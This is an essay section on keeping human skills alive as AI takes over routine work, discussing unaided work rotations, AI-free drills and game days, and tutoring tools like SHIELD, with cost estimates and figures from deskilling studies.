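AI can build the skills people need to take over its work, but mostly when they are doing the task themselves and want to understand it. Someone who hands the whole task to an agent gets the finished work but doesn't learn how to do it. An employee who has to close ten tickets by five o'clock has a good reason to ask for solutions rather than explanations.

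### Keeping people in practice

Companies can have staff take turns doing routine work without AI. If each of the shop's 38 support workers took one routine case an hour, at five minutes each, the shop would need about three more people. It could also choose those cases at random and use them as the control group that most support desks lack. The extra staff would help somewhat in an outage, but there would be far too few of them to cover it.

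If a developer spends a share *s* of her time working unaided, and the agent makes her *m* times as fast, she loses *s*(1 − 1/*m*) of her output. If she works unaided for a tenth of her time and the agent makes her five times as fast, she loses 8%. She can't lose more than 10%, however fast agents become. If she spends that time on the invoice program, she also stays familiar with the code she may have to repair.

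Unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still performed almost half of their colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without it. If their skill really fell, alternating between aided and unaided work did not prevent it. They may have needed feedback on what they missed, which ordinary work seldom provides.

Drills with the AI switched off can supply that feedback. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) recommends scheduled practice without AI, in routine work or simulations, and measuring performance separately with and without it. A support desk could use old chats whose correct outcome is known. A worker could then learn within minutes that she had overlooked the missing $60, without any harm to a customer.

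The company would have to block access to the AI during a drill instead of asking people not to use it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings.

For rare failures, InfoQ (2026) recommends simulated incidents, including "game days", where engineers practise responding to a staged failure, and "chaos engineering", where they deliberately introduce faults to see how a system responds. A team could practise on a copy of the invoice database that someone has left half-converted. Half a day a month for all six engineers would take 36 working days a year, or about $29,000 at $800 a day. Counting drills, each engineer would face 14 incidents a year instead of two. By practising on the company's own systems, engineers would also see what has changed since they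 last looked.

The incidents in a game day have to vary, as planted errors do. Participants also know that a game day is happening, so they practice fixing problems but not noticing them.

It is uncertain how much any of this raises *c*. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". A large company could test its drills by assigning them to a random half of its engineers, then giving everyone an unfamiliar fault to repair without AI.

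### Tools that teach during the work

A cheaper way to preserve skill may be to have the AI teach while it works. Yao describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades and avoided the loss in exams, but it did not improve exam grades.

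*AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a more elaborate teaching system. People who used it learned more than those with a plain AI assistant, by 0.56 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over an AI in the role of a teacher was smaller (0.34) and could be due to chance. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by instructing its existing assistant to teach, which costs almost nothing to try. The study tested people immediately afterwards, so it does not show how much they would remember in a takeover months later.

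Both systems were for people who had set out to learn. Mehra and colleagues built a prototype called SHIELD for developers who are trying to get work done. It operates alongside Claude Code as follows:

1. The coding agent records each change, its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
2. SHIELD looks for an idea in the change that the developer may not know, based on code she has written herself and her earlier answers.
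3. It puts a question about the idea in a queue, which she can open whenever she likes.
4. If her answer reveals a gap, it offers a short lesson and later checks whether she understood it.

Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested whether developers learn from SHIELD. The queue avoids interrupting people, but a busy developer can ignore it forever. A team could require an answer before she merges an important change, but this would take a few minutes and bring back some of the interruption. SHIELD also favours ideas that are useful in other projects. It might teach her how to convert a database safely but never ask whether she knows that the accountant's monthly report still reads the amounts as dollars.
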